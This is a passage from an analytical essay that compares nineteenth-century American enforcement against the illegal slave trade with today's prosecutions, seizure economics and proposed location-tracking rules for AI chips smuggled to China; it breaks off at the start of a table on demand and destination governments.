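Three-quarters of the defendants worked on the ships. By this time most American slave ships were supplying Cuba, and Spanish and Portuguese merchants controlled the business. Even most of the people charged as owners were agents for someone else. All twelve buyers were charged in the case of the yacht *Wanderer*, the only landing in the United States whose buyers the government prosecuted in more than twenty years.

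Hugh Thomas, in *The Slave Trade* (1997), counted 74 slaving cases in American courts between 1837 and 1860. He found that courts convicted few captains and gave those few trifling sentences, which most avoided.

The government did better against ships than against people. To take a ship, it sued the vessel itself in a civil case, which it could win without proving who had paid for the voyage and without sending anyone to prison. A court could therefore condemn a ship while a jury in the same city acquitted the crew.

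### Why cases failed

Some cases ended before they reached a court. In 1823 the U.S. attorney at Pensacola stopped one on his own by telling the customs collector that he could not sue a captain under the coastal rules, and the collector could not overrule him.

Other cases collapsed over who owned the ship. In June 1839 a British naval crew brought two suspected slave ships, the *Eagle* and the *Clara*, into New York. Both had American flags and papers, but evidence on board pointed to Spanish owners. A joint British-Spanish court at Sierra Leone had already declined to deal with them because of the flag. The U.S. attorney in New York, Benjamin Butler, then declined to proceed because the owners appeared to be Spanish. A ship with papers from one country and owners from another could thus fall outside both countries' courts. A cloud company in Singapore whose real owners may be Chinese presents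 American officials with a similar problem.

Even when a case reached a Southern jury, strong evidence did not guarantee a conviction. In August 1858 the navy captured the *Echo* off Cuba with more than 300 captives on board and took the ship to Charleston. A grand jury refused to indict the crew. Prosecutors tried again, and in April 1859 a trial jury acquitted all the sailors. One of the sailors' lawyers, Leonidas Spratt, was a leading campaigner for reopening the slave trade. The captain, whose case went to Key West, also went free.

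The *Wanderer* landed about 400 people on the Georgia coast that November. Charles Lamar, a Savannah businessman from a prominent family, had organised the voyage. Supreme Court Justice James Wayne, who was also from Savannah, presided over the trials there and told the grand jurors that the law was valid. The juries still convicted nobody of slave trading, though Lamar served thirty days for helping to free one of the defendants from jail.

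In Charleston, federal judge Andrew Magrath weakened the 1820 act in the case of William Corrie, the yacht's registered owner. He held that it applied to people who kidnapped free Africans, not to those who bought people already enslaved in Africa. Almost every slave trader could claim to have bought people who were already enslaved.

The government did seize the yacht, but Lamar bought it back at auction for about $4,000, far below its value, after knocking down the only other bidder. The Bowie brothers had likewise recovered seized captives from the government at a low price.

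The 1818 rule on proof could fail when the government could not find the captives, as happened with the *Clotilda*, the last known slave ship to reach the United States. In July 1860 its captain, William Foster, landed 110 captives near Mobile, Alabama, and then burned the ship. The planters who had backed the voyage hid the Africans in the swamps and later divided them up. Federal officers opened cases against two men who had received captives, but the marshal could not find any of the Africans. Without a captive to produce, the government could not shift the burden of proof to the defendants. The court dropped the cases in January 1861, as Alabama left the Union. A New York newspaper had dismissed the landing as a hoax, and archaeologists did not identify the wreck until 2019.

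Defendants who expected to lose could often flee, because courts released them on bail and a captain who failed to return lost only the money. In 1861 judges raised bail to $10,000 for two men in New York and $5,000 for another, but even these sums were small beside the profits. The *City of Norfolk*, a ship that New York agents sent out, took 987 people on board at Whydah in West Africa and landed the 562 who survived at Cárdenas in Cuba. If buyers paid only $500 for each of them, the sale brought in $281,000, and bail of $10,000 was less than 4% of that.

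Some convicted slave traders also received leniency. In 1854, James Smith, captain of the *Julia Moulton*, became the first person a jury convicted under the 1820 act. The verdict did not stand, and he pleaded guilty to a lesser charge and received two years. Presidents pardoned at least eight people for slave trading in the twenty years before 1862, a substantial share of the few convicted. Even Abraham Lincoln, whose administration prosecuted slave traders hard, pardoned Albert Horn, the agent behind the *City of Norfolk*, in May 1863. Horn had received a five-year sentence the previous October.

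### The hanging of Nathaniel Gordon

Nathaniel Gordon of Maine was the only slave trader executed under the 1820 act. In August 1860 an American warship captured his ship, the *Erie*, off the African coast with 897 captives on board, and the navy took the survivors to Liberia. A court had condemned the ship and sold it by 4 October, but Gordon was not convicted until November 1861.

Gordon later told a newspaper that under President Buchanan his jailers treated him with "kindness" and let his friends visit. He was ready to plead guilty to a misdemeanour. Delafield Smith, who became the U.S. attorney in New York in April 1861, complained that nobody had prepared the case. The jury at Gordon's first trial did not convict him. Smith then sent detectives to search the ports of New York and Boston for sailors from the *Erie*, and they found four who testified that Gordon was still in command after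 the Africans came on board.

That testimony countered a defence that had worked for others, the claim that the captain had sold the ship to foreigners in Havana and sailed on as a passenger. Gordon also said that he was not an American citizen. The second jury convicted him in twenty minutes. Lincoln refused a pardon, and the marshal hanged Gordon in New York on 21 February 1862.

The law had not changed since 1820, but this time a prosecutor spent money to find witnesses, the judge doubted the usual excuses, the jury sat in New York rather than Charleston, and the president let the sentence stand.

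The change frightened people in the slave trade. An informant told the British consul in December 1861 that slave traders awaiting trial would probably forfeit bail rather than appear in court. Several others had learned of their indictments and left the country before officers came for them. According to shipping records, 46 slave voyages set out from American ports between 1859 and 1862 and only one between 1863 and 1866.

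Prosecutions do not fully explain that fall, because the Civil War disrupted shipping and an 1862 treaty let the British navy search American ships. Convictions made New York dangerous for traders, but some also moved abroad, beyond the reach of its courts. Voyages from European ports hardly declined, from 21 to 19, while those from everywhere else fell from 122 to 4. The informant had predicted that traders would buy ships in New York and equip them in ports such as Liverpool, Cádiz and Marseille.

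### The chip cases so far

Federal prosecutors have brought at least six cases over smuggled AI chips, against seventeen people and one company.

| Case | People charged | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, August 2025: Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang | 2 | Both arrested; probably the case behind a sentence of a year and a day |
| Tampa, November 2025: Hon Ning Ho, Brian Raymond, Cham Li and Jing Chen | 4 | Arrests |
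| Houston, December 2025: Alan Hao Hsu, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan | 3, and Hsu's company | Hsu and his company pleaded guilty; Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty |
| California to Thailand | 3 | Charges |
| New York, March and December 2026: Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang, Ting-Wei Sun and Shuwei Shao | 4 | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang is a fugitive |
| Los Angeles, October 2026: Greg Lui | 1 | Arrest |

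The cases vary greatly in size. The Justice Department accuses the four Tampa defendants of conspiring to export Nvidia processors, and *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) puts the wire payments from China at $3.89 million. Lui, who owned a technology company near Los Angeles, allegedly smuggled more than $300 million worth of servers, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). An FBI official said Lui had sold them to the Chinese government.

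The clearest success for prosecutors is Sun's guilty plea in the Super Micro case, in which he admitted four conspiracies, to break the export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters story, dates the plea to 8 October 2026. EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November. The agreement requires Sun to provide information and testify if prosecutors ask. He is under home detention in New York and is due to be sentenced on 8 September 2027. Liaw is due in court on 3 May 2027. Like the four sailors in Gordon's case, Sun could be a witness who can describe from the inside what the defendant knew.

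Sentences so far look light beside the maximum. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main export-control statute, allows up to 20 years in prison for each violation. The first prison term reported in these cases was one year and one day. A federal court in California imposed it in June 2026 on a Chinese national for conspiring to export AI chips to China, according to *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough 2026). The defendant was probably Geng or Yang, whom the same prosecutors' office had charged the previous summer. The Justice Department accused the two of exporting chips worth tens of millions of dollars.

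One defendant's sentence is weak evidence of how judges will punish larger schemes. Hsu faced up to ten years on his smuggling charge and five on the export charge, but he agreed to cooperate and could receive less, according to Covering Katy News, a local outlet in Texas. Defendants higher up in a scheme have more valuable information to offer in plea bargaining, so its organisers may have the most to trade.

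Prosecutors have also had setbacks in court. EconoTimes reports that a judge excluded key evidence in one of the cases, but it doesn't name the case. In the Houston case, the government's own conduct caused the difficulty. Many of the chips in that case were Nvidia H200s, and The Wire China, a news magazine, notes that the Justice Department announced its charges on the same day in December 2025 that President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to China.

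Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered prosecutors to hand over internal White House records about Trump's chip deals. Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* explains that the order in effect treated the president as part of the prosecution team. Liz Cannon, who used to supervise export cases at the Justice Department, suggested that prosecutors might need a Commerce Department licensing officer to tell the jury that the president's remarks had not changed the rules at the time. Hoyt withdrew the order on 15 June 2026 and delayed the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026).

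Defence lawyers in 1859 could ask a jury why a sailor should hang for bringing in enslaved people from abroad when any planter could legally buy them from Virginia. A defence lawyer in Houston can similarly ask why his client should go to prison over a chip that Nvidia may now sell to the same country with a licence. The legal answer is that the defendants had no licence and the rules applied when they shipped the chips. It is unclear whether a jury would find that persuasive, and none of the six cases has yet produced a reported jury verdict.

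Juries are probably less likely to acquit now than they were in Charleston. Jurors there lived among slaveholders, and many believed that the law insulted the South, whereas few American jurors have any stake in Chinese companies getting chips. Federal prosecutors also bring stronger cases, or fewer weak ones, than they did in the 1850s. The Pew Research Center found that only 290 of about 72,000 federal defendants were acquitted at trial in fiscal year 2022. Export cases are harder to prove than most because the government has to show that the defendant knew he was breaking the law, but the chip smugglers' text messages, false leases and replaced labels are good evidence of that.

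The weaker point today is that few people face charges, and those charges come late. Epoch AI estimates that about 449,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025, and seventeen people have faced charges. The Super Micro scheme allegedly began around October 2023, so if Liaw's trial starts in May 2027, it will come about three and a half years later. By then, a Chinese laboratory will have had a smuggled H100 for most of the chip's useful life.

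Companies pay fines more often than people go to prison. Fortune (2026) reported in May that BIS had announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures in twelve months over semiconductor technology smuggled to China. But $252 million of that came from Applied Materials, which had shipped $126 million worth of chipmaking equipment through a Korean subsidiary, and another $95 million came from Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software. These two cases made up more than four-fifths of the total, and neither concerned AI chips. Fines work against firms like these because they have assets and want to stay in business, but the U.S. attorney in Houston said Hsu's company had "virtually no assets or resources".

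### When smuggling pays

Suppose a smuggler buys a shipment for C and can resell it for m times as much. If officers seize a fraction p of his shipments, and he loses only the goods, his average profit on each is

(1 − p) × m × C − C.

Smuggling is profitable on average as long as the share of shipments seized is below 1 − 1/m, where m is the resale price divided by the cost. If chips resell at 1.5 times their cost, smuggling is profitable unless officers seize more than one shipment in three. At twice the cost, they must seize more than half. Freight and bribes add to the cost and lower the threshold.

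A fine lowers the break-even seizure rate further. If each seizure also brings a fine of f times the shipment's price, smuggling is profitable only while p is below (m − 1) ÷ (m + f). The table uses a fine of twice the shipment's value, which is what Applied Materials paid.

| Resale price as a multiple of cost | Break-even seizure rate, goods only | Break-even rate with the fine |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 20% | 8% |
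| 1.5 | 33% | 14% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |

The actual multiple seems to be about 1.5, or somewhat more. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips sold in China for about 50% more than in the United States. In the Taiwanese case over 130 servers, the smugglers made about $286,000 on each one that got through. If a server cost $350,000 to $450,000, the average for servers shipped from Malaysia and Indonesia, the multiple was between 1.6 and 1.8. A B300 server probably costs more than that average, which would bring the multiple closer to 1.5.

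Some smugglers who were caught may therefore have lost money. The 56 servers that Taiwanese customs stopped were worth about $22 million at $400,000 each, slightly more than the estimated $21.2 million profit on the 74 that got through. In the Houston case, the $50 million in seized chips and cash was at most 31% of the $160 million in exports and attempted exports, just under the seizure rate at which smugglers break even on chips that resell for 1.5 times their cost.

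The odds of seizure are much lower for smuggling as a whole. Dennis adds up the sums in the Super Micro, Lui, Houston and Tampa cases and gets about $974 million. The Houston seizure is about 5% of that, and the 50 H200 chips seized by the Tampa agents hardly change the figure. At $30,000 a chip, $50 million would buy about 1,700 chips, or 0.4% of Epoch AI's figure of 449,000 for the whole trade. Officials do not announce every seizure, but even if they had stopped ten times as many chips, the rate would be about 4%.

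At such rates, seizures explain little of the price gap. If officers seize 5% of shipments, a smuggler can cover his losses by charging about 5% more for the rest. Most of a 50% premium must therefore come from other things, such as middlemen, the risk of prison and the scarcity of the chips.

The same calculation works for captives, though it requires counting people as the smugglers did, with a death on the march treated as a loss, like a seizure. Agents at Amelia Island paid $175 to $250 for a captive. The prices inland planters paid are less certain. A court valuation in Savannah put the captives from the *Tentativa* at a little over $300 each, which may have been low. The historian U. B. Phillips put the price of a prime field hand in Georgia at about $1,000 in 1818, but newly arrived Africans sold for less. The $600 in the middle row is the price from the earlier example of the Bowies'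 auctions.

| Inland price | Break-even loss, bought at $250 | Break-even loss, bought at $175 |
|---|---|---|
| $300 | 17% | 42% |
| $600 | 58% | 71% |
| $1,000 | 75% | 83% |

A smuggler who bought captives for $250 each and sold them for $600 could lose 58% of them and still break even. The 1818 act's fine of $1,000 a person would have cut that break-even loss to 22% if courts had imposed it after every seizure.

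Actual losses were probably far smaller. Officials sent 252 rescued captives to Africa between 1819 and 1830. If smugglers brought in 400 to 800 people a year in that period, the rescued captives were 3 to 6% of the total, and less if we exclude those taken from ships bound for Cuba. Smugglers also lost captives whom officials hired out or sold to others, so their true losses were higher. But even the lowest break-even figure in the table, 17%, is three to six times the share sent to Africa. Before 1819 a seizure was not necessarily a loss, since the Bowies made money by reporting themselves.

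A prison sentence deters a smuggler only to the extent that he expects to serve it. If a broker buys servers for $10 million a shipment and resells them for $15 million, and officers stop one shipment in ten, his average profit is $3.5 million a shipment. If one shipment in twenty leads to his conviction, prison outweighs that profit only if he would pay more than $70 million to avoid the sentence. Few people would pay that much to avoid a year and a day in prison. If every second shipment led to a conviction, the figure would fall to $7 million. Raising the chance of conviction tenfold therefore has the same effect as imposing a sentence he would pay ten times as much to avoid, and judges can impose ten years instead of one only after prosecutors win a conviction.

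The risk also adds up over repeated shipments. If each one carries a one-in-twenty chance of conviction, a broker is more likely than not to have been convicted by his fourteenth, and investigators can use old invoices to charge him for the earlier ones. However, he would have made about $49 million by the fourteenth shipment.

The calculation is different for an employee who helps for a fee. Someone paid $100,000 to produce a false lease, with the same one chance in twenty of conviction, should refuse if avoiding prison is worth more than $2 million to him. Many people with a career and a family would refuse. Prison may therefore be a stronger deterrent to the warehouse manager or salesman whose help a smuggler needs than to the smuggler.

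None of this applies to a defendant whom American courts cannot reach. The United States has no extradition treaty with China or Taiwan, and prosecutors say that Chang, the fugitive in the Super Micro case, lives in Taiwan. An American prison sentence matters to someone in his position only if he travels. Otherwise he risks only goods and money, and the break-even rates of one in three or one in two apply again. Taiwan can prosecute people on its own territory, as it did in the case of the 130 servers, and two of Sun's accounts at a Taiwanese bank are frozen, but a buyer in China faces neither risk.

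That buyer may also be the one who loses the money when officers seize a shipment. In the Houston case, more than $50 million from China helped fund the purchases. If buyers pay in advance, the American smuggler risks little of his own money, but he faces prison while his funders do not. The slave trade to Cuba divided the risk in much the same way, with merchants in Havana financing the voyages and American courts trying the sailors.

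## Naval patrols and inspections abroad

How often a smuggler loses a shipment depends on where officers may search and what they may seize. Interdiction means stopping a shipment on its way rather than discovering it afterwards. In most of the chip cases, investigators uncovered the scheme after servers had left for China. A warship that caught a slave ship at sea took the vessel from its owners and kept the people on board out of the slave market.

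Every patrol had legal limits, and smugglers arranged their voyages around them.

| Officers | What they could lawfully stop | What they could not |
|---|---|---|
| US Navy, from 1819 | American ships anywhere; any ship off the US coast carrying captives for sale there | Foreign ships on the high seas |
| Royal Navy, before 1862 | British ships, and those of countries that had signed search treaties | American ships |
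| Both navies, after 1862 | Each other's merchant ships, near Africa and Cuba | Ships of countries without a search treaty |
| BIS officers abroad | Nothing on their own authority; they may inspect if the host government agrees | Any shipment |

### The 1819 act and the first African cruises

In March 1819 the U.S. Congress authorised the President to send warships to the African coast and voted $100,000 to carry out the law. Commanders could seize any American vessel intended for the slave trade, wherever they found it and even if it carried no captives. The President was to send rescued captives out of the United States and appoint agents in Africa to receive them, which legally ended the state auctions of captives.

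Crews still kept half the proceeds of a condemned ship, and they now earned $25 for each person they delivered to a marshal or agent. At that rate, the crew that captured the *Erie* was due $21,675 for the 867 people the navy landed from it in 1860. For an empty ship, a crew received only half the auction price. The bounty therefore rewarded commanders who let a slave ship load before seizing it. Critics said the same of the Royal Navy's bounty, which was also paid by the head.

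Five American warships cruised off West Africa in turn between 1820 and 1823. The first, the *Cyane*, also escorted the *Elizabeth*, which was taking 86 Black emigrants to found a settlement for the American Colonization Society. The warships seized about ten suspected slave ships, nearly all empty. Lieutenant Robert Stockton of the *Alligator* took several that flew French colours because he believed the flags were false. France protested, and the one case that reached a court in Boston ended with the ship going to the French consul.

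The navy then moved its ships to the Caribbean to hunt pirates. In 1824 American and British negotiators signed a convention that would have let each navy search the other country's merchant ships, but the Senate removed the American coast from the area where searches were allowed, and Britain rejected the amended text. The two countries did not agree to mutual searches until 1862.

### What became of the people on the *Antelope* and the *Guerrero*

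On 29 June 1820 the revenue cutter *Dallas* seized the *Antelope*, a Spanish slave ship, off Florida with about 280 Africans on board. A privateer had captured the ship at Cabinda, in west-central Africa, and added captives from an American ship and from ships under the Portuguese flag. In the federal court at Savannah, Spain and Portugal claimed the captives as their subjects' property, and the privateer's officer claimed the ship as a prize. The cutter's captain wanted $25 for each captive if the Africans were free, or a salvage award if they were slaves. The district attorney argued that they were free.

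The case lasted seven years. In 1825 Chief Justice John Marshall held that the slave trade offended natural justice but did not violate the law of nations, and that no navy could search foreign ships in peacetime without permission. American courts therefore had to return captives to any foreign owner who proved his claim. Nobody could show which ship each person had come from, and a lower court had ordered a lottery to choose who would stay enslaved. In July 1827 officials sent 120 people to Liberia. Another 30 to 40 went to the Spanish claimants and were enslaved in Florida. About 125 of the original 280, or 45%, had died or disappeared during the case.

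In December 1827, 121 Africans reached Key West from the wreck of the *Guerrero*. The marshal moved them to St Augustine and hired them out to planters until Congress paid for their passage to Liberia. About ninety arrived there in 1830.

These two ships carried roughly 210 of the 252 people whom officials sent to Africa between 1819 and 1830. A revenue cutter caught the first near Florida, and the second ran aground while a British warship was chasing it. The cruisers off Africa accounted for almost none of the 252. Most of the 252 had not been on the smuggling routes through Georgia and Louisiana, so officers stopped a smaller share of the captives smuggled into the United States than the 3 to 6% that the total suggests.

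### Eighty guns

The Webster-Ashburton Treaty of 1842 settled the border with Canada and committed the United States and Britain to patrol the African coast. Article VIII, printed by govinfo in *A Treaty To settle and define the boundaries*, required each country to keep a squadron there with at least eighty guns in all. The squadrons were to be independent and to enforce each country's laws "separately and respectively", and neither country gained any right over the other's ships. The article was binding for five years, after which either government could end it.

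The drafters set the quota in guns, which was a poor measure because slave ships seldom fought. American Heritage's *Patrolling The Middle Passage* notes that two frigates could meet the quota, while ten small vessels could watch five times as much coast. Between 1842 and 1857 the American squadron averaged four ships, compared with eighteen in the British squadron.

| Period | American warships off Africa | Suspected slave ships taken there | People found on board |
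|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–1823 | Five, in turn | About 10 | Very few |
| 1824–1842 | Occasional visits | Few | Very few |
| 1844–1858 | About four at a time | 21 | About 900, on the *Pons* in 1845 |
| 1859–1861 | More ships, some of them steamers | 15 | At least 3,900, on five ships |

The captures in the last two rows add up to the USS Constitution Museum's total of 36 suspected slave ships between 1844 and 1861. Commodore Matthew Perry captured one ship in two years as the squadron's first commander, and a New Orleans court released it, according to Fandom's *Africa Squadron*. The chapter on 1855 to 1857 in Canney's *Africa Squadron*, a history of the patrol, is titled "cruising to no reward".

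### Why the squadron caught so few ships

The squadron's base was in the Cape Verde Islands, 800 miles from the slave markets of the Gallinas River and about 2,000 from the Congo. Ships spent more than half their time in port or in transit. In the mid-1840s the *Truxtun*, under a commander keener than most, spent 181 days of its 468-day tour (39%) cruising on station. If the other ships did as well, a squadron of four had between one and two ships on patrol at any moment to cover several thousand miles of coast.

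The American patrol was thin. In 1848 the sailors of an American merchant ship, the *Mary Ann*, realised that their captain meant to buy captives and put him ashore. They went down the coast looking for an American warship to surrender to, found none, and sailed back to New York, where a court took away their wages.

The warships were also poorly suited to the work. Slave traders could see the tall masts of a frigate like the *Constitution* from far off. Britain sent steamers to West Africa early on because they could catch a sailing ship in light wind, but American officers did not get the steamers they asked for until shortly before the Civil War. Fear of disease also kept patrols away from the river mouths where traders took captives aboard. *Patrolling the White Man's Grave*, a study of illness in the two squadrons, explains that the British resumed inshore blockades only once crews had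 quinine.

The Navy Department's orders put the protection of American trade and of Liberia ahead of catching slave ships. Southern congressmen encouraged the department to go slowly. In 1860 the commodore reported that the squadron had done its duty "in the face of positive discouragement from the Department".

The 1819 act allowed officers to seize a ship with no captives aboard, but they still had to persuade a court that its owners intended to buy captives, and an officer whose seizure failed in court risked a lawsuit for damages. Extra water casks, grated hatches and a cargo of handcuffs were good evidence, though a captain could give innocent explanations for some of them. American courts eventually condemned ships on such evidence when it was strong. A commander who wanted certainty had to catch a ship in the short time between loading captives and reaching the open ocean.

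In 1859 the navy moved its supply depot closer to the slaving coast and began sending steamers to both Africa and Cuba. These changes brought results within months, and Kent State University Press's *Slave Ships Captured with Africans in 1860* (2010) lists eight ships taken in 1860 with captives on board, seven of them by steamers.

| Where the navy captured them, 1860 | Ships | People on board | Landed in Liberia or New York | Share |
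|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Cuba | 4 | 1,514 | 726 | 48% |
| Off the Congo | 4 | 2,971 | 2,809 | 95% |

The place of capture mattered more to the captives than anything officers did afterwards. Those taken off the Congo had been at sea for a few days. Those taken off Cuba had already crossed the Atlantic, and they waited at Key West before the government shipped them back. Both groups were sent to Liberia, which was not home to either. Of those taken off Cuba, 295 died at Key West, and most of the other 490 or so who never landed in Liberia presumably died at sea.

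This surge shows that the number of earlier captures depended as much on choices in Washington as on the difficulty of catching slave ships. But the surge was small compared with the trade. At least a hundred slave ships left New York in the twenty months to August 1860, while the Africa Squadron took about two years to make its 15 captures.

### Sheltering under the American flag

The right of search is one country's permission for another's navy to stop and inspect its ships. By 1840 Britain had obtained it from every major maritime power except the United States, using diplomacy, money and force. The United States refused partly because British warships had taken sailors off American ships before the War of 1812, and partly because Southern politicians did not want Britain policing slavery. From the mid-1830s, Britain's treaties increasingly let its officers seize ships that carried slaving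 equipment but no captives.

A slave trader of any nationality could therefore protect himself by buying an American ship. The seller stayed on as captain and kept the American papers, while the real owners travelled as passengers with a second set in Spanish or Portuguese. The crew raised the American flag if a British cruiser approached, and the Spanish "passenger" became the captain if the cruiser was American. American Heritage mentions ships with as many as four captains, each with matching papers. In 1839 a British crew ignored the American flag on the *Catherine* and found about 350 pairs of handcuffs, two logbooks in different languages and written instructions for deceiving a boarding party.

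The *Rebecca* got past British patrols in 1859 by taking freed Black emigrants from New Orleans to Liberia, which meant its papers were in perfect order. British officers stopped the ship and let it go. Its owners, two Spaniards traveling as passengers, then loaded nearly 1,200 captives near the Congo and landed them in Cuba, where they were worth about $400,000. After paying the crew and burning the ship, the owners made a profit of about $150,000.

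In 1840 the commander of the *Grampus* agreed with British officers at Sierra Leone that he would search suspected slave ships flying the American flag and hand over to the British those flying any other. Later officers asked to cruise in pairs, one ship from each navy, but Washington refused. Some American officers instead approached suspected ships under British colours, so that the crews would raise the American flag and place themselves under American law. This may be how the navy caught Nathaniel Gordon, whose crew on the *Erie* raised the American flag as the American steamer *Mohican* approached.

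In 1861 the US government brought most of the squadron home to blockade the Confederacy and needed Britain to patrol for slave ships. The two countries signed a new treaty on 7 April 1862, and it took effect on 20 May, according to UK Parliament's *Treaty between Great Britain and the United States of America*. It let naval commanders with the proper instructions search and detain either country's merchant ships suspected of slaving or of fitting out for it, but only in waters near Africa and Cuba. The Hongkong Government Gazette's *Annex (A) to the Treaty between Great Britain and the United States* prints those instructions. Mixed courts, with judges from both countries, were to decide the cases but appear never to have heard one.

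An idle court can mean that nobody enforced the treaty or that nobody risked breaking it. The collapse of slave voyages from American ports after 1862 suggests the second, although Gordon's execution and the war also discouraged them. Traders using Spanish ships already faced British search, so the treaty removed only the extra protection of the American flag.

### What the British squadron achieved

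Britain's West Africa Squadron shows how much a navy could do with more ships and wider powers. It began with two ships in 1808 and had around 25 by mid-century, with about 2,000 sailors and another 1,000 recruited locally. By 1860 it had captured about 1,600 slave ships and freed 150,000 people, while some 2,000 of its sailors had died, mostly of disease. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape (1999) estimate that Britain's whole campaign against the trade cost nearly 2% of national income a year for sixty years, including higher sugar prices and lost commerce as well as ships.

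The British squadron took about 31 slave ships a year, against the Americans' two. Even assuming it always had eighteen vessels, which overstates its size in the early decades, each vessel took about 1.7 slave ships a year, more than three times the American rate of 0.5. British officers could seize ships of many flags, so the gap reflects their legal powers as well as their effort.

Slave ships carried roughly 3 million people out of Africa after 1807, and the 150,000 freed were about 5% of them. The historian David Eltis (1987) estimated that a larger share of slaving voyages, about one in five, ended in capture, many before any captives were on board. The squadron's effect on the traffic is uncertain because owners replaced some lost ships and decided against sending others.

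The accounts of the *Rebecca* help explain why a one-in-five risk of capture did not end the trade. Its owners spent about $250,000 to earn $400,000. Even if each capture cost them the whole outlay, they could have lost more than one voyage in three and still broken even. The slave trade to Brazil collapsed only after British warships entered Brazilian harbours in 1850.

### Inspecting chips abroad

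In an end-use check, a BIS officer looks at the hardware, compares serial numbers with the export records and asks who uses it. A check before shipment can lead BIS to refuse a licence, but a later check can at best detect a diversion. The clearest interdictions of AI chips so far are seizures by officers on their own territory, such as Taiwanese customs' seizure of 56 servers.

BIS has few people for this work. In 2024 it had about a dozen export control officers abroad, responsible for every kind of controlled good, and one of them covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. The agency's budget that year was about $191 million, one-thirteenth of what Company-1 allegedly spent on Super Micro's servers in two years. Congress raised it to about $235 million for 2026. Megaspeed alone imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware into the region that one officer covered. Relative to the trade it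 had to police, BIS seems to have had even less capacity there than the Africa Squadron had with its four ships.

Even with more officers, the United States would need other governments' permission for inspections, because its officials have no authority on foreign soil. In China, the Ministry of Commerce arranges their visits. After the ministry had delayed checks for long periods, BIS announced in October 2022 that a company would go on a list of unverified buyers if a government blocked a check on it for sixty days. After another sixty days, the company could go on the Entity List, which cuts it off from most American technology. Chinese officials then began to allow more checks. The United States now presses other governments to allow inspections, as Britain once did. Some transit countries have also adopted their own controls. Malaysia has required permits for exporting or transshipping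 American AI chips since July 2025.

Even a permitted inspection can fail if the people being inspected know it is coming, as the Super Micro defendants allegedly did when they staged dummy servers.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering whether chips should report their location. The Chip Security Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require a security mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote, but the bill's action record, reproduced in wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act* (2025), lists a vote of 42 to 0.

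Supporters then sought to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The Chinese government denounced the plan in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose agreement the sponsors needed, agreed on 3 December (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The defence bill that congressional negotiators published on 8 December includes new requirements for companies to track their chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). On that date, the House could vote within days, but the requirement was not law. The bill would also ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months.

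Despite the name "tracking", the committee's version would let the Commerce Department settle for on-site audits or statements from companies instead of location signals. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the audits need only be "periodic". They would not have to be unannounced, as good inspections are, and the department would have up to a year to impose any mechanism. The objection about audits is strong, given the Super Micro allegations.

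Companies dispute whether signals are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing. Since December 2025, Nvidia has sold a tool that lets customers monitor their chips and could indicate which country the chips are in.

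### Would location reporting replace the right of search?

The usual design relies on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key built into its hardware, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so

greatest possible distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds.

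If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 15 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres and cannot be in mainland China. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot speed it up, so he cannot make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Johor. A slow reply proves little, because networks are often slow. The method is also weaker near China's borders. Hanoi is about 150 kilometres from China, so a server there would need a reply in under 1.5 milliseconds to rule out that a chip had been moved across the border.

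Like the right of search, a location check on chips would let enforcers verify a claim they usually could not verify otherwise. Without that right, British officers could not check whether a ship flying an American flag was American. BIS can seldom verify the address on a purchase order without asking a foreign government. A chip that responds from the right place would confirm the address without a visit. Smugglers could not pass the check with dummy servers, which lack the key needed to respond.

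The right of search also let an officer seize the ship and free the people on it. An exporter could learn from a chip's reply, or its failure to reply, that something was wrong, but only after the chip had gone, and no American officer could retrieve it from Shenzhen. The checks would mainly help stop the next shipment. Company-1 allegedly bought servers for two years. If the first few thousand chips had stopped responding within a month, Super Micro would have had grounds to refuse the rest, and Liaw would have found it harder to argue with his compliance staff. A broker who buys only once through a new shell company would have no later shipments to lose.

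Smugglers would also look for ways to evade location checks, as slave traders used their papers to evade inspection. They could keep a chip off the internet, though that would make it stand out, or try to extract its key and answer the checks from somewhere else. A Chinese company that rents chips in a Malaysian data centre would not need to evade the checks, because every chip would correctly report that it was in Malaysia. Chips already in China would report their location only if their owners installed the software.

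## Demand, legal substitutes and the destination government

The amount of smuggling depends on buyers as well as on enforcement. A buyer who can get the same thing legally at a similar price has little reason to break the law. Smuggling also depends on whether the destination government wants the ban to work. The United States, Cuba and Brazil all banned the import of captives, but smugglers landed far more people in Cuba and Brazil.

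| | Ban in force from | Period | Captives landed illegally | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
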